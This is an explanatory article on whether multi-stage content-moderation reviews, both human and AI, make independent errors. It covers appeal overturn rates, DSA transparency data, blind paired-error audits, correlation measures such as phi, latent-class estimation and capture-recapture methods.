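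A platform can find errors in closed cases by re-checking a random sample, but the result still depends on who checks it. Meta reported that its estimate of how often people see nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% after it changed reviewer training and workflows, and it attributed the apparent increase to how reviewers labelled the samples.

### When the platform holds the evidence

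An outside reviewer cannot judge a removed post without seeing it, and usually only the platform still has a copy. Appeals Centre Europe therefore asks the platform for the content. If it receives nothing within 30 days and the post is still online, staff may use the link the user supplied. Otherwise the Centre may make a default decision, which finds for the user without reviewing the content.

From April 2025 to March 2026, the Centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions. It left these out of its overturn rate, which was 59%. Counting them as overturned would have raised the rate to 88%. Default decisions do not show whether the platforms were right, so the share of all decided disputes in which platforms were wrong could be anywhere from 17%, if they were right in every default case, to 88%, if they were wrong in every one. The 59% is a good estimate for all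 the disputes only if the default cases resemble the reviewed ones.

The cases the Centre reviews probably don't represent all the eligible disputes it receives, because platforms supply content much less often in some kinds of dispute than in others. Account suspensions made up 44% of eligible disputes, but the Centre reviewed content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 such cases. It overturned the suspension in 35% of those it reviewed, compared with 52% for removed content and 63% for content that stayed up. If the Centre had reviewed each type in proportion to the eligible disputes it received, and these rates had held, its overall overturn rate would have been about 49%.

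The reviewed account cases may not be typical either. Meta sent content to Appeals Centre Europe in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre says that platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide the material in most account cases. Some platforms said they could not find it, and others sent only the user's profile text. Some claimed that suspensions for repeated violations fell outside the relevant part of the DSA, which the Centre disputes.

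A platform that withheld content selectively could make itself look more accurate. Suppose it is wrong in 50 of 100 disputes and sends the outside body the content in 40 of the 50 cases it got right but only 10 of the 50 it got wrong. That body would overturn 20% of the decisions it reviewed, although half of the platform's decisions were wrong. There is no evidence that any platform does this deliberately. The same distortion could arise by accident if, for example, a platform keeps better records of serious violations than of borderline posts.

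YouTube's results are the clearest example of an outside review stage that depends on the stage it checks. Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports that YouTube sent Appeals Centre Europe no content in the Centre's first ten months, and that the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about the platform. YouTube has since begun to send some material, but the Centre received only two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google, YouTube's owner, in the year to September 2026.

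The Journal reported that the Centre overturned 93% of the YouTube decisions it reviewed that year, compared with 67% for Facebook. This difference is weak evidence that YouTube makes more mistakes. Since Google sent almost nothing, nearly all the YouTube posts that the Centre could review must still have been publicly available, so the 93% figure doesn't measure how often YouTube wrongly removes videos. The Facebook figure probably includes more removals and account suspensions, which the Centre has overturned less often.

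Some disputes are decided without testing whether the platform's original decision was correct. The Journal reported that the Centre decided 1,950 disputes in the platform's favour on procedural grounds, after concluding from the platform's reply that the case fell outside the DSA's dispute rules. In another 10,000, the Centre received no content and found for the user.

A default decision may not help the user much in practice. The platform does not have to restore the account, and the Centre says it receives little consistent information about whether platforms follow its decisions. The number of overturned decisions therefore does not show how many mistakes were corrected. In the three civil society groups' cases, the Centre knew of only a handful of decisions, out of more than 1,000, that platforms had carried out. It also overturned TikTok's decision to leave up an AI-altered news broadcast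 about the war in Ukraine. The video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content but was still online in mid-April 2026.

### Comparisons between rules

Overturn rates are more useful for finding rules that a platform should examine. The table gives the Centre's results for the year to March 2026 and includes only cases in which staff reviewed the content.

| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
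|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 45% of 77 | 70% of 1,433 |
| Violence and crime | 60% of 20 | 75% of 183 |
| Fraud and scams | 58% of 33 | 80% of 45 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 48% of 229 | 61% of 18 |
| Harassment and bullying | 43% of 40 | 37% of 79 |
| Restricted goods and services | 65% of 100 | 0% of 19 |

The two columns are most informative together. For restricted goods, the Centre often restored removed posts but never found that a platform should have removed a post it had left up. This suggests that platforms enforce the rule too strictly, so an audit could start with innocent posts that resemble adverts for banned goods. For hate speech, the Centre found many errors of both kinds. Making the rule stricter or looser would not solve this, but platforms may need clearer instructions or reviewers who know the language better.

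Even this comparison has limits. Many of the hate speech reports came from specialist organisations, while individual users may have filed more of the others. Some cells also contain very few cases. Even if the 45 fraud cases had been a random sample, which they were not, the margin of error around 80% would have been about 12 percentage points either way. The later report's 86%, from 1,098 cases, is less subject to chance, but who chose to complain affects it just as much.

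Comparing platforms on one type of rule removes some of these differences. For posts that people reported as hate speech, the Centre overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions to leave them up, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's. Each figure comes from at least 190 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between TikTok and YouTube. But the platforms have different rules and users, and the groups that submit disputes may search one platform more thoroughly than another. A fairer test would have one organisation sample reported posts in the same way on all four platforms.

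Before treating a swing like the one in cross-check's overturn rate as a change in accuracy, a platform would need to know whether the same kinds of cases reached the later review stage in both periods.

### How reliable are the European totals?

The number of reversals gives a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, since platforms have little reason to reverse decisions they consider correct. Turning that minimum into a rate requires the total number of moderation decisions. The DSA requires platforms to send a statement of reasons for each decision to a public database and to publish totals in transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for eight large platforms in the second half of 2025.

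The platforms submitted 630 million statements to the database in those six months, or about 2.5 billion in two years at the same pace. The 165 million appealed decisions would be about 7% of that total, and the almost 50 million reversals about 2%. This comparison is rough, because the Commission's figures may cover other platforms and the number of decisions changes over time, but it suggests that the 30% describes only a small part of all moderation.

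The totals are unreliable for some platforms. The table compares how many actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions. These counts should be about the same in both sources.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
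| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

If YouTube had reversed 100,000 of these actions, the share reversed would be 59% according to the database but 0.3% according to its report. For Facebook, the two sources would give similar shares. Trujillo and colleagues did not include appeals among their five main checks, so their results do not show that the Commission's count of appeals is wrong. The results are still a good reason to ask how each platform arrived at its figures before comparing reversal rates. The Commission discussed the database and the reports with platforms and national regulators in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

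The data are also a poor basis for comparing AI moderation with human moderation. Facebook and Instagram said in their reports that they used automation extensively, but they marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it had supposedly made them on the same day users posted the content. Anyone who used these labels to calculate separate overturn rates for software and people would put many decisions in the wrong group.

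Platforms now also report the accuracy of their automated systems, and a high figure can be consistent with a high overturn rate on appeal. Facebook reported a precision of 96%, meaning that 4% of its automated actions were mistaken, while the Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. By the odds formula, both figures could be correct if a wrongful removal was about 29 times as likely as a correct one to reach the Centre and have its content reviewed. That is plausible after several rounds of selection, but Facebook and the Centre may also disagree about which removals were wrong.

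Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, presumably after rounding, but a recall of 52%, which means its automated systems caught only about half of the violations. Both figures are possible because most posts break no rule. A system can therefore judge almost every post correctly and still miss half of the violations. Someone would have to report a missed post before an appeal could reveal the mistake.

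## How is independence between stages measured?

To find out whether two stages make the same mistakes, a platform has to give both the same posts and count the ones both get wrong. It cannot calculate this number from their separate error rates. It cannot use overturn rates either, because the decisions people appeal are not typical. The test requires both stages to judge posts that one of them would normally never see.

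### A blind test on the same posts

The basic design has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of posts, including posts that an early stage cleared and posts that nobody reported.
2. Have each stage judge every post in the sample without seeing the other stage's verdict.
3. Get a reference verdict on each post from people who belong to neither stage.
4. Separate the violations from the innocent posts. In each group, count the posts that both stages judged correctly, that only A got wrong, that only B got wrong, and that both got wrong.

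A chain's own records cannot replace the random sample. In a unanimous-removal chain, stage B sees only the posts that stage A flagged. An audit of those posts can show how often B repeats A's wrongful flags, but not how often B would wrongly flag the posts A cleared. Both rates are needed to tell whether the two stages' wrongful flags are independent. Violations that A missed never reach B. Medical research has the same problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that researchers usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test result.

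The verdicts have to be blind because a visible verdict can change the next one. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI model listed all of a clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. That analysis covered just 58 cases, but the difference is large. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be unusually careful, so the platform should mix the sample into their ordinary queues. It should also use many reviewers from each stage, since two individuals may not be representative of their teams.

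Unreliable reference verdicts can add false joint errors to the count or hide real ones. Suppose two stages each wrongly flag 10% of innocent posts, independently of each other. If ten of the 1,000 posts that an expert panel calls innocent actually break a rule, and both stages rightly flag those ten, the count of joint errors will be about 20 instead of 10. If the panel misreads a rule in the same way as both stages, their joint errors will count as correct verdicts. Meta's precision checks have this weakness, because a post that two labellers misjudge in the same way never reaches the tie-breaker.

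In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how much random mistakes in the reference verdicts affect the measured correlation between judges' errors. They had ten AI judges (five models, each with two kinds of prompt) choose the better of two answers. When they reversed between 1% and 10% of the reference verdicts at random, the average correlation stayed between 0.208 and 0.226. But these judges were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad reference verdicts barely changed their apparent errors. For reviewers who are right 95% of the time, the same bad verdicts could account for most of the cases where both reviewers appear to be wrong.

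A blind test measures the effects of hard posts, shared training and shared instructions, but not the effect of seeing the earlier verdict, which needs a separate comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest randomly dividing reviewers into two groups and showing the verdict to only one. If an experiment is impossible, they suggest a difference-in-differences analysis of past data. For example, one team might start to see first-stage verdicts, and the share of first-stage mistakes it repeats might rise from 30% to 42%. If the share rises from 30% to 33% over the same period in a team that still works blind, the estimated effect of seeing the verdict is 9 percentage points, provided the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

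Their paper does not describe a full test of independence, because none of its methods counts the posts that two reviewers both got wrong.

### Why violations and innocent posts need separate tables

Agreement between two stages does not show whether their errors are independent, so a reference verdict is still needed. Suppose half of 1,000 posts break a rule, and two stages independently misjudge 10% of the posts that break it and 10% of those that don't. Their verdicts will agree on 82% of the posts and have a correlation of 0.64. The verdicts correlate because both stages are usually right, and the correlation would be higher if the stages were more accurate.

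Counting errors is better than counting agreements, but combining the two groups can still be misleading. In both examples, the stages' errors are independent within each group of 500 posts.

| Example | Innocent posts wrongly flagged | Violations missed | Joint errors in all 1,000 posts | Joint errors expected from the combined error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages are lenient | 5% by each | 40% by each | 81 | 51 |
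| A is strict and B is lenient | 30% by A, 5% by B | 5% by A, 30% by B | 15 | 31 |

In the first example, the excess of joint errors arises because violations are harder than innocent posts for both stages, but the combined figures make the stages seem to share a weakness. In the second, the combined figures make the stages seem to compensate for each other's mistakes, even though among posts of the same kind, a mistake by one stage makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. A platform that looked only at the combined figures might reorganise the first pair of stages unnecessarily.

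Real dependence can also differ between the groups. Visokay and colleagues tested two AI-text detectors whose false alarms were independent but whose misses were not. A combined figure for those detectors would have depended mainly on how much AI text was in the sample.

### One table, five measures

Suppose a blind test includes 1,000 posts that break no rules. Stages A and B each wrongly flag 100 of them, including 40 that both stages flag.

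| | B errs | B is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A errs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A is correct | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, B would err on 10% of A's 100 mistakes, or 10 joint errors. Several measures express how far 40 is from 10.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | 40 / 1,000 | 4% |
| Ratio to expectation | 40 / 10 | 4 |
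| Conditional error rate of B after an error by A | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Phi | (0.04 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) | 0.33 |
| Effective number of stages | 2 / (1 + 0.33) | 1.5 |

The joint error rate matters most to users because, when both stages must agree to remove a post, it is the wrongful-removal rate. But it does not separate accuracy from independence. The joint error rate is 4% for two independent stages that each err on 20% of innocent posts, and also for two stages that both err on the same 4% of innocent posts.

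The ratio to expectation isolates the dependence between stages, but its maximum varies with their error rates. If two stages each err 10% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 10, because they cannot both err in more than 10% of cases. If each errs half the time, the maximum is 2. Ratios from audits with different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

The conditional error rate is the most practical figure for a platform deciding whether to add stage B after stage A, because it gives the share of A's mistakes that B would repeat. It doesn't measure independence on its own. If B errs on 40% of all innocent posts and is independent of A, it will also err on 40% of the innocent posts that A wrongly flagged. The rate also depends on which stage's mistakes it is calculated from. If B had wrongly flagged 200 posts instead of 100, with the same 40 in common, B would repeat 40% of A's mistakes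 but A would repeat only 20% of B's.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to errors that either happen or don't:

φ = (p_AB − p_A × p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two error rates and p_AB is the joint error rate. Phi is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the stages err on exactly the same posts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, prefers phi to kappa, which mixes how common errors are with how closely they are related. Phi does not completely avoid this problem, so it can be low even when the second stage shares all of its errors with the first. If A errs on 10% of posts and B on 1%, phi cannot exceed 0.30, even if A errs on every post that B gets wrong.

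Phi also leaves out accuracy, and greater accuracy can more than make up for a stronger correlation, as it does with the detector Pangram 4. Hossain and colleagues compared three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with five smaller models that anyone can download. The leading models were right 92% of the time, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The smaller models were right 66% of the time, and their correlation was 0.20. These figures imply that two typical judges would both be wrong about 5% of the time if they came from the leading group and about 16% of the time if they came from the smaller models.

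### What does "1.5 stages" mean?

The effective number of stages comes from a formula that survey statisticians use for samples whose members resemble each other:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of stages and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The average error rate of correlated stages varies more from sample to sample than that of the same number of independent stages. The formula gives the number of independent stages whose average would vary by the same amount. The result never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3 in the worked example, however many stages a platform adds.

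Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, which judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average phi was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single model.

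The multiplication rule does not work with the effective number. In the worked example, 1.5 independent stages with a 10% error rate would give a joint error rate of 3.2% (0.1 to the power of 1.5), but the actual rate is 4%. In the earlier example with hard posts, the effective number is exactly two. Two independent stages would both err on 1% of innocent posts, but the three actual stages all err on 1.28%. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, or mean that a few judges could replace the whole panel.

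The average correlation between reviewers can fall while their joint decisions get worse. Suppose five reviewers each err on 10% of innocent posts and decide by majority. In the hard-posts example, every pair has a correlation of 0.25, and the majority errs on 6.4% of innocent posts. If three of the reviewers instead misread the same rule, they might all err on exactly the same 10% of innocent posts, while the other two err on other posts and never on the same one. The average correlation then falls to 0.22 and the effective number rises from 2.5 to 2.6, but the majority errs on 10% of innocent posts. Hossain and colleagues found the same effect when they concentrated errors in a small group of AI judges. A platform should therefore check the correlation for each pair of stages before averaging.

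### Can verdicts alone reveal error rates?

Reference verdicts are expensive, and for some rules the experts disagree too, so statisticians have tried to estimate error rates from the reviewers' verdicts alone. They usually use a latent-class model, which treats the correct answer as a hidden variable and finds the error rates and violation rate that best explain how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

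Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for observers who record patients' details. The calculation starts with a guess at the correct answer for each case, such as the majority verdict, and uses these guesses to estimate each observer's error rates. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

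Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough to estimate the tests' error rates if researchers apply them to two populations. Two tests produce four combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100%, so one population gives three independent figures. But there are five unknowns: the share of people with the disease and two error rates for each test. A second population gives three more figures and, if each test's error rates are the same in both populations, adds only one unknown, its own share of people with the disease. The six figures can then determine the six unknowns, as long as the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

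The method also requires the tests' errors to be conditionally independent, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Independence was less clear in their own example, because it compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, in a school district and a sanatorium. Even so, their estimates that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases were close to the 3.0% and 3.3% found in patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed.

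A platform could apply the same method to two review stages, with a random sample of posts as one population and user-reported posts as the other. Both assumptions would be doubtful. Reported posts are probably harder to judge than random ones, so error rates may differ between the two populations, and stages that share instructions are unlikely to make independent errors.

The second problem can produce badly wrong results without warning. Suppose the stages in the worked table behave the same way on violations, so that each misses 10% and both miss 4%. Suppose also that 10% of the posts in one queue and 50% in the other break a rule. Even with unlimited data, Hui and Walter's method would estimate each stage's error rate at 6.4% instead of 10%. Multiplying these estimates would give a joint error rate of 0.4%, about a tenth of the real 4%.

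The estimates are too low because the stages disagree on only 12% of posts, whereas independent stages with a 10% error rate would disagree on 18%. Because the method assumes independence, it can account for the lower disagreement only through lower error rates. The model has six unknowns and is fitted to six figures, so it would match the data exactly and the fit could not test the assumption of independence.

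With more stages, the data contain more figures than the model needs, so analysts can check how well it fits. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found that these checks work poorly. They simulated four tests in 504 different settings and made the first two tests miss many of the same patients. A model that assumed independence typically put the share of patients those two tests detected about 9 percentage points too high. It also underestimated the other two tests' accuracy on healthy people. The usual checks identified the dependent pair only 10–12% of the time and wrongly pointed to the other pair 50–65% of the time.

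If two content review teams misread a rule in the same way, they could appear to confirm each other, and a third team that reads the rule correctly could appear to make most of the mistakes.

More complicated models allow for dependence. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, include a hidden characteristic of each patient that makes several tests more or less likely to be right, much as a hard post affects every reviewer. In their simulations, allowing for dependence reduced precision only slightly, so they recommend it even when researchers are unsure whether the tests are dependent. They also found large biases when researchers treated one imperfect test as perfect. Platforms that treat an audit team's verdict as the truth risk similar bias.

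The analyst still has to choose how to model the dependence, and may not be able to tell from the verdicts which model is right. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different kinds of dependence fitted the data equally well but gave different estimates of the error rates. A few hundred careful reference verdicts are therefore likely to be more useful than a better model applied to millions of ordinary verdicts. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share.

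Estimating error rates also requires reference verdicts, because reweighting the existing verdicts cannot supply missing information. Kohli compared his panel's accuracy with the accuracy nine independent judges of the same quality would have achieved. Dawid and Skene's method and a simpler weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the two.

### Estimating the violations that everyone missed

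A platform can estimate how many violations two stages both missed by using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and then count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose both stages search the same set of posts. A finds 80 violations and B finds 70, including 60 that A also found. B has therefore found 75% of A's violations. If B finds 75% of all violations, the total is 70 / 0.75, or about 93:

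estimated total = 80 × 70 / 60 ≈ 93

The two stages found 90 different violations between them, so the estimate implies that they both missed only about three.

If the stages tend to find the same violations, this estimate is too low. Suppose there are really 120 violations. B still finds 60 of the 80 that A found, but only 10 of the 40 that A missed, so both stages miss 30. The method would again give 93, because those 30 are not in any of the three counts it uses. Since every stage tends to find the obvious violations, a platform should normally treat the result as a minimum.

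The estimate can also be too high. For example, if A mostly searches text and B mostly searches video, they will have few finds in common however thorough they are. Wrongful flags also inflate the estimate, because a post that only one stage wrongly flags adds to that stage's finds but not to the overlap. Someone therefore has to confirm the finds first, but confirming 90 posts takes much less work than getting reference verdicts on the thousands that both stages cleared.

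Capture-recapture does not work on the ordinary records of a unanimous-removal chain. B sees only what A flagged, so everything B finds is also on A's list, and the formula always gives A's own total. For the method to work, B must also search posts that A cleared. A third independent search would let the platform estimate some of the dependence between pairs of searches, but the platform would still have to assume that nothing makes all three miss the same posts.

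### Planted test cases

A platform can add posts with known answers to the reviewers' queues, so it doesn't have to find a reference verdict. It can include as many violations as it needs, even if they are rare in practice, and send the same posts to every stage.

The main weakness of planted posts is that reviewers may recognise them. A planted post might come from an account with no history, or closely resemble an example from training. Suppose two reviewers each err on 10% of real posts, independently, but both recognise the same half of the planted posts and judge those correctly. Each will then err on only 5% of the planted posts, and both will err on 0.5%, twice the 0.25% that independence predicts from their measured rates. The platform would underestimate their error rates and find a dependence that does not exist on real posts. Copying real posts, including their account details,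 would make recognition less likely.

Planted cases also test only for mistakes that someone anticipated. While Meta had lost track of its exception for discussing prisoners' conditions, nobody there could have planted a post to test it. Random samples are better at revealing unknown problems, provided the people who give the reference verdicts know the full rules.

Planted cases can also test the reference verdicts. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) studied AI systems that review computer code and first checked the AI scorer that would judge their findings. The scorer rejected all 12 fabricated findings and accepted 11 of 12 real ones. Because the sample was so small, Kwon estimated that the share of fabricated findings the scorer would reject could be as low as 75%.

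### How many posts does a test need?

Joint errors are rare, so a small test may find none even when the stages are strongly dependent. If the true joint error rate is p, the chance of finding no joint errors in n posts is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n when a test finds none. Finding no joint errors in 300 innocent posts therefore means only that the rate is probably below 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 posts with no joint errors.

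A platform can distinguish between two specific possibilities with fewer posts. In the three-stage example, all three stages err on 0.1% of innocent posts if their errors are independent and on about 1.3% if some posts are harder than others. Suppose the platform tests 230 innocent posts and concludes that the errors are dependent if all three stages err on at least two of them. It will detect the dependence 80% of the time if the rate is 1.3%, and will wrongly report dependence about 2% of the time if the rate is 0.1%. To detect it 95% of the time, the platform would need about 480 posts and a threshold of three joint errors.

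These sample sizes are small because 1.3% is thirteen times 0.1%. They also count only innocent posts. If 2% of posts break a rule, a random sample needs about 11,500 posts to contain 230 violations. A platform can reduce this number by sampling more heavily from posts that users reported or software flagged. It then has to weight each post to reflect its chance of selection and still include some posts that were neither reported nor flagged.

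The number of different posts matters more than the number of verdicts. Hossain and colleagues compared sets of AI answers, first counting every judge's vote as a separate observation and then counting each question once. In up to 28% of comparisons, a difference was statistically significant only when they counted every vote. Kwon ran each AI reviewer three times on the same eight cases, and one reviewer found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs while another found it in 14. The difference was significant when Kwon treated all 24 runs as independent (p = 0.017), but not when Kwon treated the eight cases as the units (p = 0.0625). Similarly, 50 copies of one meme in a platform's sample provide little more information than one copy, so counting each copy separately in the 3/n rule would give a limit that is much too low.

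### An audit proposed for hospitals

The most complete version of the blind test is the paired-error audit, which Amoei and colleagues proposed for hospitals that plan to use a language model. Clinicians first record their diagnosis and plan without help. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard chosen in advance. Afterwards, it repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers.

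In an invented example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. The clinician alone errs in 8.0% of them, the model alone in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would err in about 0.71% of cases. The observed rate of 1.5% is 2.1 times as high, and even the lower end of its 95% confidence interval (0.9% to 2.5%) is above 0.71%.

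They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the joint error rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. If the confidence interval includes this limit, the hospital would have to audit more cases or restrict where it uses the model. This requirement is very hard to meet because independence predicts about seven joint errors in 1,000 cases and the limit is between eight and nine, a difference that can easily arise by chance. Even a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

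A strict limit on the ratio could also reject a useful second check. In the example, the model is wrong in 15 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it is right in 84% of them. An independent model with the same accuracy would be right in 92.5%. Phi is only 0.10. The hospital benefits less than it might have expected, but the model is still usually right when the clinician is wrong. A platform might do better to limit the joint error rate, with a lower limit for the most harmful kinds of post. Amoei and colleagues also recommend a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

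The audit is so far only a proposal. Amoei and colleagues had no measurements from a working hospital, and they knew of no published table of this kind for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. According to *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (2026), reports on the accuracy of ordinary medical tests also often omit the data needed to work out how two tests perform together.

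It is unclear whether any platform has published joint error data for its review stages. Meta's integrity reports give precision and prevalence, and the harmonised European reports cover the accuracy of automated systems, but neither shows how often two stages err on the same post. If Meta's comparison of AI models with human reviewers used the same posts for both, Meta could publish the joint errors for violations and innocent posts without reviewing anything again.

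## What makes review stages more independent, and what does it cost?

A platform whose stages repeat each other's mistakes can hide the first verdict from the second reviewer, separate the teams, or choose a second reviewer who finds different posts hard. It can also change which posts get a second review and what happens to them while they wait. Most of these remedies take reviewers' time, which the platform could otherwise use to make the first stage more accurate.

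### Hiding the first verdict

Blind re-review removes the influence of the earlier verdict, but both reviewers can still go wrong when a post is hard or their instructions are bad. The best measurements come from fingerprint examiners, because researchers can test them on prints of known source. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers in 6 of 4,083 comparisons (0.1%), but wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. A study of palm prints, summarised in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, found a similar imbalance, with rates of 0.7% and 9.5%.

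Examiners wrongly matched six pairs, and no two examiners made the same wrong match. Other examiners gave 143 verdicts on those pairs, so a blind second examiner would probably have caught all six mistakes. Wrong exclusions overlapped more. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude the same pair 0.85% of the time, compared with 0.3% if their errors were independent. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one pair that included a badly distorted print.

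About seven months later, 72 of the examiners judged some of the same pairs again without being told they had seen them before. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, used the results to compare two ways of checking exclusions. The last row of the table shows the result expected if errors were independent.

| Second check | Wrong exclusions caught | Wrong exclusions left, as a share of same-finger comparisons |
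|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.8% |
| Same examiner, months later | 70% | 2.7% |
| Another examiner, blind | 81% (estimated) | 1.7% |
| Another examiner with independent errors | 91% | 0.8% |

Much of the benefit came from a second look, even by the same person. If a platform has only one moderator who reads a language, that moderator could still catch some of their own slips on appeal. But no appeal can wait seven months, and a moderator who still remembers the post will probably repeat the first verdict. The same moderator also won't catch errors that come from misunderstanding the rule.

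A second examiner may agree with the first partly because they know what the first decided. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, a study of real cases, found that the odds of disagreement were about five times as high when the check was blind, meaning the second examiner didn't know the first's conclusion. For example, if 5% of open checks led to disagreement, about 21% of blind checks would. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher status. They consider open checks worse than useless, because they give the impression that two people reached the same conclusion independently.

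The evidence doesn't fully support that. Nobody knew the right answers in the field study, so some of the extra disagreements may have been new mistakes by the blind examiner. An open check can still catch an obvious error. The status effect may also be weaker in content review, where the later reviewer is often the more senior one.

Hospitals have long used second checks, usually by having two nurses verify a medicine before giving it. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most studies in that review did not define independent checking or measure whether nurses did it. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, some checks are independent, while in others one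 nurse primes the other with the expected answer. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse also make double-checking harder.

The hospital evidence therefore shows that a record of two checks doesn't prove two independent judgements were made. It doesn't show that independent checks fail. Content platforms have an advantage over hospitals because their software can hide the first verdict from the second reviewer. The problem of heavy workloads applies more directly to platforms, since a moderator with a long queue has the same reason to hurry as a nurse on a busy ward.

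The fingerprint figures apply less well to moderation. Examiners had several weeks for about 100 comparisons and could answer "inconclusive", as they did in 27 of the 143 other verdicts on the six wrongly matched pairs. A moderator usually has to choose between removing a post and leaving it up. Moderators also disagree about what a rule means, whereas two prints either come from the same finger or don't. In the wampum belt case, the second reviewer didn't know the first verdict and still made the same mistake.

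Keeping a review blind requires extra work. If the second queue contains only posts that the first stage flagged, its reviewers know the first verdict. Ulery and colleagues recommend mixing in cases that received other decisions. In the earlier example, the first stage flagged 11,500 of 100,000 posts. Adding 11,500 randomly chosen cleared posts would double the second stage's work, and those posts would include only about 39 missed violations. The extra reviews would find more violations if the platform chose cleared posts that users had reported.

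### Separate teams and queues

Separate reporting lines address another shared cause of error, pressure from the same managers. A reviewer may hesitate to remove a major advertiser's post if the advertiser's account manager can influence the decision. Meta's cross-check system gives extra review to posts from listed accounts and some other posts. In its opinion on cross-check, the Oversight Board asked for a separate workflow for speech that matters for human rights, so that this speech would not compete with content from Meta's business partners for reviewers.

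Meta replied in early 2023. It said it would fully implement 11 of the 32 numbered recommendations, partly implement 15, assess one, and take no further action on five. Several of its answers directly concern the independence of review stages.

| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate systems for human rights and business priorities | In part: it would separate them where possible |
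| A review team that does not report to public policy staff or to people who manage relations with affected users | In part: business considerations would always exist, and public policy staff would still give advice |
| Two or more employees from different but related teams to approve additions to the lists | In part: it offered audits and quality checks instead, because extra approvers would take staff from urgent cases |
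| Two teams with separate reporting lines to approve automatic bars on enforcement | Fully: it said several teams already governed the process |
| Two such teams to audit those bars | In part: it offered yearly audits and quality checks, but not the second team |

When Meta answered "in part", it sometimes accepted the aim but refused the measure that would have added a separate check. In many of the other answers, Meta promised to explore an idea, so they are better evidence of what it was willing to consider than of how cross-check changed. Meta renamed the list route Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024, which did not in itself make the route's stages more independent.

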